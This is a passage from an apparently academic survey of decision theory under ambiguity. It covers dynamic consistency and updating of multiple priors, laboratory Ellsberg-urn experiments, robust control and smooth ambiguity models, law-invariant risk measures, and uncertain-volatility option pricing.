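Siniscalchi's sophisticated chooser updates every prior and plans for her later preference reversals. When green pays 1, a tree that lets her bet only on blue after "not green" is worth 2/3 to her, and one that lets her bet only on red is worth 1/2. A tree that offers both bets is also worth 1/2. Adding the option to bet on red lowers the first tree's value, so an observer can infer from how she ranks the trees that she expects to take that option.

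Siniscalchi draws this inference only when the decision maker strictly prefers one bet at the later node. Under conditions that nearly all the standard models meet, extending the axiom to ties would bring back a version of the sure-thing principle and rule out the Ellsberg choices.

In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature: A Critical Assessment* (2009), Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued that the dynamic behaviour of ambiguity-averse people discredits the whole approach, because anyone who accepts the Ellsberg choices as rational must also accept conduct that most economists would call absurd. For example, a sophisticated chooser may refuse free information. Someone who updates in Hanany and Klibanoff's way is sensitive to sunk costs, since two people with the same priors, news and options can bet differently merely because one of them would have won money if the ball had been green.

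Al-Najjar and Weinstein preferred to treat the Ellsberg choices as a mistake. In their view, people learn to avoid unknown odds because whoever offers a bet in ordinary life can often manipulate the odds, and they carry the habit into experiments where it does not apply.

Siniscalchi replied in the same year that a person who refuses free information is avoiding the freedom to act on it. In the urn example, when green pays 1 and there is no announcement, she bets on blue, which is worth 2/3. If there is an announcement but she must fix her bet beforehand, the value is still 2/3. If she may choose freely after hearing the announcement, the value falls to 1/2, so the loss of 1/6 comes from her freedom to act on the news.

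This explains the refusal but doesn't fully answer the criticism. People often bind themselves because they expect temptation or a change of taste, and neither is present here. She needs the commitment only because of how she handles probabilities, which is what Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to. Their own account also has a difficulty, because many of Oechssler and Roomets's subjects avoided the ambiguous colour even though nobody could have rigged the bet.

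In games, foresight may be hard to avoid. Some games have no shared set of priors that is rectangular for every player. Aryal and Stauber conclude that these games must be analysed move by move with sophisticated players, unless players may hold different beliefs about the same opponent or such games are excluded.

### When the data arrive

Statisticians face the same problem when they choose a procedure before they see the data. Minimax regret, a popular criterion, picks the procedure with the smallest worst-case expected regret. Regret is the shortfall from the best decision one could have made knowing the truth. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, discuss a case in which few people would follow this criterion.

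A coin toss assigns each of 1,100 patients to one of two treatments. By chance, 1,000 get treatment A, of whom 550 recover, and 100 get treatment B, of whom 99 recover. The minimax-regret rule recommends the treatment with the most recoveries in excess of half the patients who received it. The excess is 50 for A and 49 for B, so the rule recommends A, even though the observed recovery rate is 44 percentage points higher for B, with a standard error of about 2. Lim and Park prove that every prior that supports the rule as a worst case assigns probability one to the true rates differing by only about 2.3 points, so no data can change this.

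A fair coin would almost never split the patients so unevenly. But Lim and Park also simulate trials with 1,000 patients and find that the rule sometimes rejects a treatment that passes an ordinary significance test, mainly when recovery rates are close to 0 or 1.

Their remedy is to plan as a sophisticated chooser would. The statistician states one probability distribution for the data and, for each possible data set, the set of beliefs she will use after seeing it, such as every value inside a confidence interval. She then finds the worst case for each data set and averages these worst cases using the stated distribution. They call the resulting criteria dynamically consistent minimax loss and minimax regret. A procedure that is best by such a criterion is still best after the data arrive. For minimax loss, this amounts to using a rectangular set in which the distribution of the data is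 unambiguous, so it does not help someone who is unsure of that distribution.

Choosing the worst case after seeing the data can also contradict what a decision maker believed before. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* gives the example of an official considering a policy. The policy's effect in a study population is −2 or 2, with equal probability, and its effect in her own population is within 1 of that. She also believes the effect in her own population is 0 on average. Before she sees the data, the policy is therefore worth 0 under all her priors.

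Suppose that the data will reveal the effect in the study population. If that effect is 2, the lowest expected effect in the official's own population is 1, and if it is −2, the lowest is −3, so the worst cases average −1. If she plans by this average, she rejects the policy, although none of her priors gives it a negative expected effect. The two worst cases come from different priors, and combining them violates her belief that the effect averages 0. If she gives up that belief and allows any effect within 1 of the study's, the direct calculation also gives −1.

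*Partially Identified Ambiguity* proves that choosing the worst case after seeing the data preserves the original set of priors exactly when each parameter value the data could identify has its own set of beliefs about whatever remains unidentified, and the decision maker can combine beliefs from these sets in any way. The paper recommends the method only in such cases.

*The Price of Relearning* (Yan, 2026) examines a different practice, in which organisations re-estimate their models when data come in and draw a new interval around the estimate instead of updating the old one, as they often do. Suppose the probability of high demand lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and a signal about demand is right 80 percent of the time. A risky action yields 1 if demand is high and −1 if it is low, and a safe action yields 0.3.

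After a favourable signal, Bayes' rule raises the lower end of the probability interval from 0.3 to 0.63 and the upper end from 0.7 to 0.90. The lowest expected value of the risky action is then 0.26, so the plan is to take the safe action. But the central estimate has risen from 0.5 to 0.8, and a manager who draws a new interval from 0.7 to 0.9 values the risky action at 0.4 and takes it.

Bayes' rule moves both ends of an interval by the same amount when probabilities are expressed as log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so the interval's width on that scale never changes. The original interval is 1.69 wide before and after the signal, but the fresh one is 1.35 wide, so the manager has removed some ambiguity that the earlier plan allowed for.

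Yan proves that no method of drawing intervals can both match Bayes' rule for each prior and converge to an intermediate probability as data accumulate, unless there was no ambiguity to begin with. The result assumes that the possible signals are varied enough and can be arbitrarily weak. Economists who dislike Chen and Epstein's interval of drifts because it never shrinks face a similar trade-off, since letting ambiguity fade with learning can lead people to reject their own earlier plans.

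### Reversals in the laboratory

Cohen, Gilboa and colleagues (2000), in *An experimental study of updating ambiguous beliefs*, used Ellsberg's bets to test whether people update every prior or only those that made the news most likely. Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009), in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, kept their three questions and added a fourth, so that they could also test dynamic consistency and consequentialism. (A journal published the study in 2012.)

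Ninety people, nearly all students, took part in Mannheim. The urn held 10 yellow balls and 20 that were blue or green, and each winning bet paid 4 euros. Subjects first made Ellsberg's two choices, one between yellow and blue, the other between "yellow or green" and "blue or green". They then made both choices again for a ball that was certain not to be green. Dominiak and colleagues excluded six subjects who reported no confidence in at least one of their choices, because these subjects were probably indifferent.

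Of the other 84, 46 were ambiguity-averse. They could not satisfy both principles, and 35 gave up consistency and kept consequentialism. Six did the opposite, and five violated both. Of the 35, 29 (82.9 percent) chose as if they had updated every prior, and the rest as if they had used maximum likelihood.

The test for consequentialism is easier to pass, since random choices satisfy consequentialism half the time and dynamic consistency only a quarter of the time. Even so, among subjects who were not neutral towards ambiguity, 79 percent were consequentialist and only 12 percent were dynamically consistent, which is below the 25 percent expected from random choices.

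Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, gave 157 people in Rotterdam real information, whereas the subjects in Mannheim only imagined receiving it. A bag held 200 coloured and numbered cards. Of the 100 odd-numbered cards, 33 were red and the other 67 were blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The even-numbered cards had the same composition. Subjects chose one colour to bet on if the drawn card was odd and one if it was even, for a prize of 10 euros.

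Someone who bets on blue for odd cards and yellow for even ones has exactly 67 winning cards, whatever the proportion of blue to yellow. A bet on red for both has 66. An ambiguity-averse person should therefore choose the mixed bet. But once she learns that the card is odd, she holds an ambiguous bet on blue and will want to switch to red.

After the first choice, someone announced whether the card was odd or even, and subjects chose again. This tested dynamic consistency. To test consequentialism, Bleichrodt and colleagues compared the second choice with a bet on another bag of similar composition, which subjects had made without any earlier choice or announcement.

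| | Dominiak and colleagues | Bleichrodt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects analysed | 84 | 157 |
| Dynamically consistent | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Consequentialist | 77.4% | 73.2% |
| Ambiguity-averse subjects | 46 | 51 |
| … who violated dynamic consistency | 87% | 47% |
| … who violated consequentialism | 24% | 26% |

The higher consistency in Rotterdam comes largely from 43 people who bet on red both times and so gave up a winning card. They had little reason to switch when they heard the number was odd or even. Bleichrodt and colleagues get a consistency rate of 38.9 percent when they don't count these people as consistent. Of the ambiguity-averse subjects who had chosen a mixed bet, 77 percent switched to red and 18 percent kept to their plan.

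Both experiments suggest that models of ambiguity-averse behaviour should keep consequentialism and allow reversals. The experiments do not show whether people foresee the reversals. The subjects in Rotterdam did not know they would choose again, so even a sophisticated chooser could not have planned for the second choice.

Denis Shishkin and Pietro Ortoleva tested a different prediction in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation* (2023). Their subjects valued bets on an urn with known, even odds and received a message about the draw. A draw from an Ellsberg urn determined whether the message was true. If the probability of a true message could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, updating every prior turns the known chance of 1/2 into a range from 0.3 to 0.7, whatever the message. A maxmin chooser should then value the bet at 0.3 times the prize.

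Ambiguity-averse subjects did not lower their valuations, while ambiguity-seeking subjects raised theirs. The averse subjects may have ignored the message because they could not judge its reliability. In the other experiments, the message "not green" was certain to be true, which may be why people appear to have updated on it.

### Evidence about a norm

Some of the violations in such experiments are probably errors unrelated to ambiguity. Dembo and colleagues scored how well a theory fitted each subject's choices by calculating how much they would have to shrink her budgets to remove every conflict with the theory. A score of 1 means a perfect fit. Only 20 of the 154 subjects were perfectly consistent with maximising any utility function. For expected utility with equal probabilities, 28.6 percent of subjects scored above 0.9. This rose to 50 percent when each subject was scored on whichever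 of two more flexible models fitted her better, but the average improvement was only 3.8 percent of the budget. People who knew all the probabilities fitted expected utility about as well as people who did not. In Rotterdam a wrong choice cost about 5 cents, so one reversal is weak evidence about the person who made it.

Even if the data had no errors, frequent violations would not refute an axiom about how people ought to choose. More than a quarter of the Rotterdam subjects chose 66 winning cards over 67, and nobody concludes from this that fewer winning cards are as good as more. The experiments are better evidence about which model predicts behaviour and who might benefit from a way to commit to a plan.

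Evidence about dynamic consistency as a norm would have to come from people's considered judgement, like that of Ellsberg's colleagues who stood by their bets. A comparable test would show subjects their own reversals, give them the arguments on both sides and let them revise either choice. Neither Dominiak and colleagues nor Bleichrodt and colleagues included such a step.

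## Which other ambiguity preferences can be consistent over time?

A maxmin chooser either includes a prior in her set or leaves it out, so a barely plausible prior can decide a choice as easily as her best estimate. Other models of ambiguity aversion avoid this by starting from a reference model or by giving the priors weights. But most versions of these models, like the maxmin model, lead people to abandon plans or to let outcomes that can no longer occur affect their choices.

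### A limit on distrust

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought robust control from engineering into economics, notably in a 2001 paper. Their decision maker has a reference model P but suspects that it is slightly wrong. She measures how far another prior Q is from P by its relative entropy,

R(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(dQ/dP)],

where dQ/dP is the ratio of the probabilities that Q and P give to a history. Relative entropy is zero when the two agree, and it is small when data could hardly tell them apart. If P treats a coin as fair and Q gives heads probability p, the relative entropy for one toss is p log 2p + (1 − p) log 2(1 − p).

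In one version of the theory, she considers every prior with a relative entropy of at most r and values a plan by its lowest expected utility over them. With r = 0.02, the probability of heads on a single toss ranges from about 0.4 to 0.6. With several tosses the set is not rectangular, because the limit applies to all of them together. If a prior reaches the limit on the first toss, it must assign heads a probability of 1/2 on every later toss.

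Hansen and Sargent keep this set and choose an updating rule to suit it. As Epstein and Schneider describe the rule, one first finds the best plan at the start and the prior Q* that is worst for that plan. At each later node, the new limit is the relative entropy that Q* has from that node on.

Suppose a coin is tossed twice, r = 0.02, utility equals the payoff, and her plan pays 1 if the second toss is heads, whatever the first was. The worst prior gives heads a probability of 0.40 on the second toss, so if the first toss is heads, she considers probabilities from 0.40 to 0.60 for heads on the second. If the plan instead pays a sure 0.5 after tails on the first toss but is unchanged after heads, the second toss matters only after heads. The worst prior can then depart further from P in that branch, and she considers probabilities from 0.36 to 0.64 there.

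Suppose the first toss is heads and someone unexpectedly offers her a choice between 0.38 for sure and a bet that pays 1 on heads. With the first plan she values the bet at 0.40 and takes it, but with the second she values it at 0.36 and takes the 0.38. Her information and options are the same in both cases, and the only difference is what she would have received after tails.

Epstein and Schneider prove that the same thing happens in a savings problem. If the price of consumption after one event changes, a person may consume differently after the other event, even though she has the same wealth and faces the same prices there. Her rankings of two plans are consistent only when one of them is the plan she chose at the start. She will therefore carry out that plan, but so would a Bayesian with the single prior Q*. Epstein and Schneider conclude that explaining one chosen plan can't be the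 whole reason for using the model.

### How large is the rectangular set?

The alternative is to enlarge the entropy set until it is rectangular. Hansen and Sargent object that the enlarged set can be far too large. Suppose the limit is still 0.02 for 100 tosses together. Take a prior that agrees with P except on the seventh toss after one particular run of six. That run has probability 1/64, so the relative entropy of the changed toss counts towards the limit with weight 1/64. If the prior makes that toss nearly certain to land one way, its relative entropy is about log 2 = 0.69, and 0.69/64 = 0.011 is well within the limit. So after any six tosses, every probability strictly between 0 and 1 for the next toss occurs under some prior in the original set.

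A rectangular set must contain every combination of these, including a prior under which heads almost never comes up from the seventh toss on. At the start, a cautious chooser with this set would pay about 0.40 for a bet on heads on the first toss and almost nothing for the same bet on the seventh. With the original entropy set, the chooser would pay about 0.40 for either bet. In continuous time the problem appears immediately, because an extreme drift that lasts only a moment uses almost none of the limit.

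Epstein and Schneider defended the enlarged set by arguing that the priors a person uses in choice need not be models she thinks possible, and that they saw no natural choice the set would rule out. Paying a similar price for bets on the first and seventh tosses looks like such a choice. They could reply that a chooser who updates every prior in the original set will value the later bet at almost nothing after six tosses anyway, so the larger set only makes her value it that low sooner. But that low value is also a reason not to update every prior in an entropy set.

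They also suggest limiting the relative entropy of each step separately. A limit of 0.02 on every toss keeps the probability of heads between about 0.4 and 0.6. The result is the ambiguous random walk with κ = 0.2, which is rectangular from the start. But this approach drops the assumption that the model as a whole is nearly right, because the total relative entropy can now grow with the number of tosses.

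### Penalties in place of a limit

Hansen and Sargent's other version replaces the limit with a penalty. A person with multiplier preferences values an act f by

V(f) = min over Q of { E_Q[u(f)] + θR(Q‖P) }.

She considers every prior, but one that differs from P lowers the value of an act only if it reduces expected utility by more than the penalty for its distance from P. A small θ means she has little trust in P. The minimum equals −θ log E_P[exp(−u(f)/θ)], the entropic valuation from the discussion of g-expectations, with γ = 1/θ.

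If P is a fair coin and θ = 50, the earlier two-period plan with utilities 100, 20, 60 and 0 is worth 45.5 after "up" and 21.5 after "down". Working backwards from these values gives 32.1 today, and so does applying the formula directly to the four outcomes. The results match because, in the backward calculation, today's exponential cancels tomorrow's logarithm and leaves an ordinary average, which obeys the law of iterated expectations.

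Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2005), in *Dynamic Variational Preferences*, treat multiplier preferences as one case of a wider class. A person with variational preferences can have any convex penalty c(Q) in place of θR(Q‖P). The maxmin rule is another case, with a penalty of zero inside the set of priors and an infinite penalty outside it. They prove that such a person is dynamically consistent if and only if she updates by Bayes' rule and her penalties satisfy

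c(Q) = c_news(Q) + β Σ Q(N) c_N(Q(·|N)).

The sum runs over the possible pieces of news N, c_N is her penalty after N, and β is the discount factor. c_news(Q) is the lowest penalty today among the priors that give the news the same probabilities as Q.

Maccheroni and colleagues explain the condition by imagining an opponent who picks the prior that hurts the decision maker most and incurs a penalty for it. The opponent can pick Q today, or can start with the lowest-penalty prior that gives the news the same probabilities as Q, then incur a further penalty to switch to Q's later probabilities after the news arrives. The equation makes the total penalty the same for both routes, so the opponent gains nothing by changing course. With maxmin penalties it reduces to rectangularity. As with rectangular sets, one can construct penalties that satisfy it by working backwards from the end.

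Relative entropy passes the test because the relative entropy of a whole history equals that of the news plus the average relative entropy of what follows, with weights Q(N). When β is below 1, the weight θ must grow by a factor of 1/β each period to offset the discounting.

Mean-variance preferences, which investors have used since Harry Markowitz and James Tobin's work in the 1950s, fail this condition. They value a payoff at its mean minus b times its variance. As long as payoffs do not vary too much, these are variational preferences with a penalty proportional to the variance of dQ/dP under P. That variance also splits into a part for the news and a part for what follows, but the weights on the later part are Q(N)²/P(N) instead of the required Q(N).

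For example, let b = 0.01 and toss a fair coin twice. If the first toss is "up", plan X pays 40 or 0, depending on the second toss, and plan Y pays 16.5. If the first toss is "down", both plans pay 40.

| | After "up" | After "down" | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 20 − 4 = 16 | 40 | 30 − 3 = 27 |
| Plan Y | 16.5 | 40 | 28.25 − 1.38 = 26.87 |

She prefers X today, but after the first toss she will find Y at least as good whatever the result, and strictly better if it is "up". Today she counts the gap between 16.5 and 40 against Y, but after "up" that gap no longer matters to her.

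Multiplier preferences have a different weakness. They rank options in the same way as an expected-utility maximiser with the single prior P and the utility function −exp(−u/θ). If P gives each colour in the three-colour urn a probability of 1/3, a person with these preferences is indifferent between red and blue and never makes the usual Ellsberg choices. To produce those choices, a modeller must treat the known chance of red separately, by first averaging utility over the known odds and then applying the penalty only to what is ambiguous. When all the uncertainty is of one kind, the person is consistent because she behaves like an expected-utility maximiser.

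### Giving the priors weights

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed the smooth ambiguity model in 2005. The decision maker has a probability π over the priors themselves and values an act by

V(f) = Σ π(P) φ(E_P[u(f)]).

If φ is a straight line, she averages the priors and maximises expected utility. If φ is concave, she dislikes acts whose expected utility depends heavily on which prior is right. The model separates her beliefs, which π describes, from her attitude to ambiguity, which φ describes.

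In 2009 they published a recursive version, which applies this criterion one step at a time:

V_t = u(c_t) + βφ⁻¹(Σ π_t(P) φ(E_P[V_{t+1}])).

Bayes' rule updates π_t as news arrives. Since each value depends only on tomorrow's values, the person is consistent by construction. But the original criterion, applied once to a whole plan, may not be consistent.

Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, found the cases in which it is. They fix an announcement with two possible results, each of which leaves at least two states possible, and assume that φ is smooth and strictly concave. Dynamic consistency and consequentialism then hold together only in three cases:

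- The probability of each announcement is unambiguous, and her beliefs about what follows one announcement do not interact with her beliefs about what follows the other.
- The announcement is ambiguous, but the probabilities after it are not.
- Both are ambiguous, φ has the exponential form −exp(−γx), up to scale and a constant, and her beliefs satisfy a further condition.

The exponential form is necessary because, under each prior, a plan's expected utility is the sum of one part from each of the two announcements. If the decision maker's ambiguity aversion falls as she becomes better off, a large payoff after the second announcement raises the total and makes her more willing to accept ambiguity after the first. Her choice after the first announcement then depends on a payoff that can no longer occur. With the exponential form, exp(−γ(a + b)) = exp(−γa) × exp(−γb), so any part that two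 plans share becomes a common factor.

Her ranking of plans after an announcement also must not depend on how likely that announcement was under a prior. Making her beliefs about the two steps independent, which is how one builds a rectangular set, does not guarantee this. An event with probability 2/3 has twice the weight in expected utility of one with probability 1/3, so the same doubt about what follows it bothers her more.

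Savochkin and colleagues give an example in which her beliefs offset this exactly. An event contains two states and has probability 1/3 or 2/3. If it has probability 1/3, the first state's conditional probability is 1/3 or 2/3, with equal weight. If it has probability 2/3, the first state's conditional probability is 1/3 with weight 1/4, 1/2 with weight 1/2, or 2/3 with weight 1/4. She has to be less uncertain about the conditional probabilities when the event is more likely, and it is hard to see why real beliefs would have this pattern.

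Researchers who want to use the original criterion with learning therefore need another way to make it consistent. *Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity* (Borgonovo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a fund manager whose pay after ten years is 0.02 plus a fifth of any amount by which the fund exceeds 1. The fund can hold a safe bond or a share with a volatility of 30 percent and an expected return of either 3 or 9 percent a year. The manager at first gives the higher return a probability of 0.8, then learns from prices which return is more likely.

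They rewrite the criterion as a minimum over probabilities for the two returns, with a penalty for departing from 0.8. They then find the worst probability for the whole ten-year problem and have the manager maximise expected utility from then on, starting with that probability and updating it by Bayes' rule. With φ a power function, the manager acts as though the higher return had a probability of 0.73 when relative ambiguity aversion is 0.01, 0.41 when it is 0.04, and 0.09 when it is 2.2.

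Option-like pay encourages managers to gamble, because they share in gains above the benchmark but not in losses below it. Borgonovo and colleagues find that raising the manager's ambiguity aversion from low to high roughly halves the share of the fund in the risky asset at intermediate wealth levels. It also widens the range of bad markets in which the best plan leaves the fund with nothing.

This method has the limitation that Epstein and Schneider found in robust control. The distorted probability depends on the pay contract and the horizon, and the manager keeps using it for ten years. A manager who applied the smooth criterion again after five years would generally find a different worst case and might drop the plan.

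### Mixing the worst and best cases

When φ is concave, none of these models describes people who seek ambiguity. The alpha-maxmin rule can describe them if α is small, because it values an act by α times its lowest expected utility plus 1 − α times its highest.

Even on a rectangular set, the rule is inconsistent for most values of α. Suppose two unrelated coins each have a chance of heads between 1/3 and 2/3, and a bet pays 1 if both come up heads. Its lowest expected value is 1/9 and its highest is 4/9, so with α = 1/2 it is worth 5/18, or about 0.28. After the first toss, it will be worth 1/2 if the coin came up heads and 0 if it came up tails. A contract that pays 0.51 if the first coin comes up heads and 0.01 if it comes up tails is worth only 0.26 before the toss, so she prefers the bet. After the toss, she will prefer the contract whichever way the coin landed.

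Patrick Beissner, Qian Lin and Frank Riedel published a consistent version in 2020. They mix the worst and best cases again at each step and then move to continuous time, where the mixture becomes part of the driver of a BSDE. In the coin example, this rule values the bet at 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 today and the contract at more than that, as consistency requires.

When the rule is applied at each step to a single Brownian motion whose drift can be anything between −k and k, the worst case contributes −αk|z| to the driver and the best case contributes (1 − α)k|z|, for a total of −(2α − 1)k|z|. Someone with α = 0.75 and k = 0.3 therefore values every payoff exactly as a maxmin chooser with k = 0.15 does. The original rule was meant to separate the amount of ambiguity from a person's attitude to it, but in this setting the two can't be inferred separately from that person's choices.

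### Monotone and recursive preferences

Marinacci and colleagues asked what all consistent preferences of this general kind have in common. In the August 2026 version of their paper, a new shock arrives in every period, as if the decision maker drew a ball from a new Ellsberg urn each time. They start with the usual requirements that her ranking be complete, transitive, continuous and not trivial. They also assume that she evaluates plans without uncertainty by discounted utility, which follows from axioms of independence and time separability. Dynamic consistency and two further axioms do most of the work:

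- **Stationarity.** Putting the same period of consumption in front of two plans, and delaying everything else by a period, including the news, does not change their ranking.
- **Monotonicity.** If one plan delivers a stream of consumption at least as good as another's in every complete history, it is at least as good today.

They prove that someone satisfies all these axioms if and only if her preferences have two representations at once. In the first, she works one step at a time:

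V(h) = u(h₀) + βI₊₁(V(h¹)),

where h₀ is today's consumption and h¹ is the rest of the plan, which depends on the next shock. In the second, she adds up discounted utility in each history and values the total once, at the start:

V(h) = I₀(Σ βᵗu(h_t)).

Both I₊₁ and I₀ are nonlinear expectations, and both must be translation invariant. They must also satisfy an equation that links them. Write W for the discounted utility of all consumption from date 1 on, and W^s for the same sum once she knows that the first shock is s. Then

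I₀(W) = βI₊₁(s ↦ I₀(W^s)/β).

Marinacci and colleagues call this generalized rectangularity. It is the law of iterated expectations if I₀ and I₊₁ are ordinary expectations, and rectangularity in the earlier sense if they are minimum expectations over sets of priors.

Translation invariance comes mainly from stationarity. If a decision maker is indifferent between a plan and a sure stream with total utility k, stationarity implies that she remains indifferent when both are delayed by one period and preceded by consumption worth a. The delayed plan, including this initial consumption, is then worth a + βk for every a, so an extra sure unit of utility always adds exactly one unit to the value. Antoine Bommier and co-authors had already shown in 2017 that I₊₁ must have this property, but they did not consider I₀.

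Conversely, a person is dynamically consistent if her preferences have the second representation with a translation-invariant I₀ and some I₊₁ solves the equation. Marinacci and colleagues propose testing for dynamic consistency by working out u, β and I₀ from a person's choices and then checking whether a solution exists. This test would need far more data than the urn experiments, which compared only a few choices before and after the news. The theorem still holds when people can learn about the shocks, with a separate pair of functionals and a separate equation for every history.

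The theorem implies that the person has constant absolute ambiguity aversion, so her attitude to an ambiguous bet, measured in utility, does not change when she becomes better off by a sure amount. If she also likes hedging, in the sense of Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion, her preferences must be variational in both representations. Variational preferences include the maxmin rule, multiplier preferences and the smooth model with an exponential φ. A recursive alpha-maxmin chooser with a small α also satisfies the theorem, but she can dislike hedging, so her preferences need not be variational.

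These restrictions are strong, since it seems natural that a richer person should worry less about an ambiguous bet of a given size. Marinacci and colleagues suggest weakening monotonicity to allow for this while keeping the recursive form. The recursive smooth model weakens monotonicity when φ is not exponential.

To see the drawback, suppose there is no discounting and φ is the square root. An urn contains either only red balls or only blue ones, and she gives each case a weight of 1/2. One plan gives her utility 17 today, and tomorrow 9 if the ball is red and 0 if it is blue, so it is worth 17 + (3/2 + 0)² = 19.25. Another gives her nothing today, and tomorrow 25 if the ball is red and 16 if it is blue, so it is worth (5/2 + 4/2)² = 20.25. She chooses the second plan, yet the first gives her more utility in total whatever the colour, 26 rather than 25 if red and 17 rather than 16 if blue.

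She chooses the worse plan because the recursive formula measures how well off she is only by what is still to come. The 16 she is sure to get tomorrow therefore makes tomorrow's ambiguity more bearable, while the 17 she receives today does not. Someone might reasonably want a sure amount to arrive together with the ambiguity, but it is harder to defend accepting a lower total in every case to get it. She never abandons a plan and she ignores outcomes that can no longer occur, so these two properties alone do not prevent such choices.

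### Valuations that depend only on the distribution

Supervisors often want a capital requirement to depend only on the probabilities of the possible losses, a property called law invariance. According to Bensaid and colleagues, Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer showed in 2009 that a law-invariant risk measure in discrete time must essentially be entropic if it is also time-consistent and translation invariant and meets some weaker conditions. The expected loss is a limiting case of the entropic measure.

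This explains why tail value-at-risk failed in the example with six histories. It is law-invariant and translation invariant but not entropic, so it can't be time-consistent in general. Shortfall measures are another family. A shortfall measure is the smallest amount of cash m for which E[l(X − m)] is at most zero, where X is the loss and l is an increasing convex function that weights large losses more heavily. Bensaid and colleagues prove that, in continuous time, a shortfall measure with a strictly increasing l is time-consistent only if l is linear or exponential.

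By their main theorem, if sure amounts keep their value, a valuation defined by a BSDE is law-invariant if and only if its driver g has the form k(y)|z|². The square comes from the scaling of Brownian motion. An exposure of λz for a period h produces the same distribution as an exposure of z for a period λ²h, so the two have the same value only if g(λz) = λ²g(z). The driver −0.3|z| fails this condition. It values B_1 at −0.3 and 2B_{1/4} at −0.3 × 2 × 1/4 = −0.15, although both payoffs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

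A person who is unsure of the drift can reasonably value the two payoffs differently. The first exposes her to an unknown drift for a year. The second doubles the exposure but lasts only a quarter as long, so the same error in the drift has half the effect. Law invariance would require her to ignore this difference and rely entirely on the reference probabilities, which she doubts.

If a valuation is also translation invariant, k must be a constant, which gives the entropic case again. Without translation invariance there are many more possibilities, but they are all certainty equivalents of the kind found in expected-utility theory. Bensaid and colleagues show that when the value of a sure amount changes over time only in a known way, every law-invariant risk measure that comes from a BSDE has the form

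ρ_t(X) = Φ⁻¹(t, E[Φ(T, X) | F_t]),

where Φ is a fixed function that is strictly monotone in the payoff. For a person who maximises expected logarithmic utility, for instance, the driver is −z²/(2y), so the deduction for a given risk shrinks as she becomes richer.

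## Unknown volatility: from the option bounds of 1995 to Peng's G-expectation

A g-expectation treats volatility as known, but volatility is the main unknown for an options dealer. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share on a given date at a fixed price, called the strike. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes showed that someone who knows the share's volatility can reproduce the option's payoff by trading in the share and lending or borrowing cash. The option's price must then equal the cost of this trading, however fast people expect the share to rise.

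Avellaneda (1997), in *An Introduction to Option Pricing and the Mathematical Theory of Risk*, gives an example with an interest rate of 5 percent and a volatility of 16 percent. A 180-day call whose strike equals today's share price costs 5.75 percent of that price. If the share rises by 40 percent a year on average, the option's expected payoff is 21.46 percent of today's price, but buyers don't need to pay that much because a dealer can produce the same payoff for 5.75 percent.

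Only doubts about volatility, not drift, therefore affect the option's price. Traders often calculate the volatility that would justify an option's market price, called the implied volatility. Avellaneda points out that options on the same share with different strikes usually have different implied volatilities, which could not happen if the share had a single constant volatility.

### The uncertain volatility model

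In 1995, Avellaneda, Levy and Paras, in *Pricing and Hedging Derivative Securities in Markets with Uncertain Volatility*, assumed only that volatility stays between two bounds, σ_min and σ_max, within which it can change at any time and in any way. They suggested taking the bounds from the most extreme implied volatilities of heavily traded options, or from past peaks and troughs in volatility. Terry Lyons published a similar model the same year.

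An option then has a range of possible prices. The highest matters to a seller, because if she charges that much and trades in the share accordingly, she cannot lose as long as volatility stays within the bounds. To find it, start from the Black–Scholes equation. With an interest rate of zero, the value V of an option at time t and share price S satisfies

∂V/∂t + ½σ²S² ∂²V/∂S² = 0.

The second derivative measures how V curves. If the price is equally likely to rise or fall by d, the average of V after the move exceeds its present value by about half the second derivative times d². Large swings therefore raise the expected value where V curves upwards and lower it where V curves downwards. The highest price comes from using the worst volatility for the seller at each point:

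∂V/∂t + ½σ*²S² ∂²V/∂S² = 0,

where σ* is σ_max if the second derivative is positive and σ_min if it is negative. Avellaneda and his co-authors call this the Black–Scholes–Barenblatt equation. Swapping the two volatilities gives the lowest price.

Suppose a share costs 100, the interest rate is zero and volatility lies between 15 and 25 percent. A one-year call with a strike of 100 costs 5.98 if volatility is always 15 percent, 7.97 if it is always 20 percent and 9.95 if it is always 25 percent. The call's payoff is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards, and a convex payoff has its lowest price when volatility stays at its lower bound and its highest when volatility stays at its upper bound. The range is therefore 5.98 to 9.95, and letting volatility change during the year does not widen it.

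Belyavski, Danilova and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Control in Financial Markets for the Uncertain Volatility Model*, prove this by working backwards through a random walk. At each step the price is equally likely to rise or fall by a percentage set by the chosen volatility. If tomorrow's value is a convex function of the price, a larger step raises its average, so the highest volatility is worst for a seller. Today's value is then also convex, and the same argument applies one step earlier.

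Many payoffs are convex over some prices and concave over others. Suppose that a dealer sells a call with a strike of 90 and buys one with a strike of 110. She owes nothing if the share ends below 90, the excess over 90 if it ends between 90 and 110, and 20 if it ends above 110. This obligation is worth 9.52 at a constant volatility of 15 percent and 9.08 at 25 percent, and no constant volatility in between gives a value above 9.52.

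A changing volatility can cost her more. When the price is low, she will probably owe little, and a large swing could raise what she owes much more than it could lower it. When the price is high, she already owes nearly the maximum, so the worst case for her is low volatility, which keeps the price there. The highest value therefore comes from high volatility at low prices and low volatility at high prices, and it is above 9.52.

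It is still below the 12.77 she gets by valuing the two options separately, with the option she sold at 25 percent volatility (15.27) and the one she bought at 15 percent (2.50). It is lower because no single path can have both volatilities at once. Avellaneda and colleagues count this property, called sub-additivity in the theory of nonlinear expectations, among the model's strengths, because it rewards a dealer for holding options whose risks partly offset one another.

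### A tree with an unknown chance of moving

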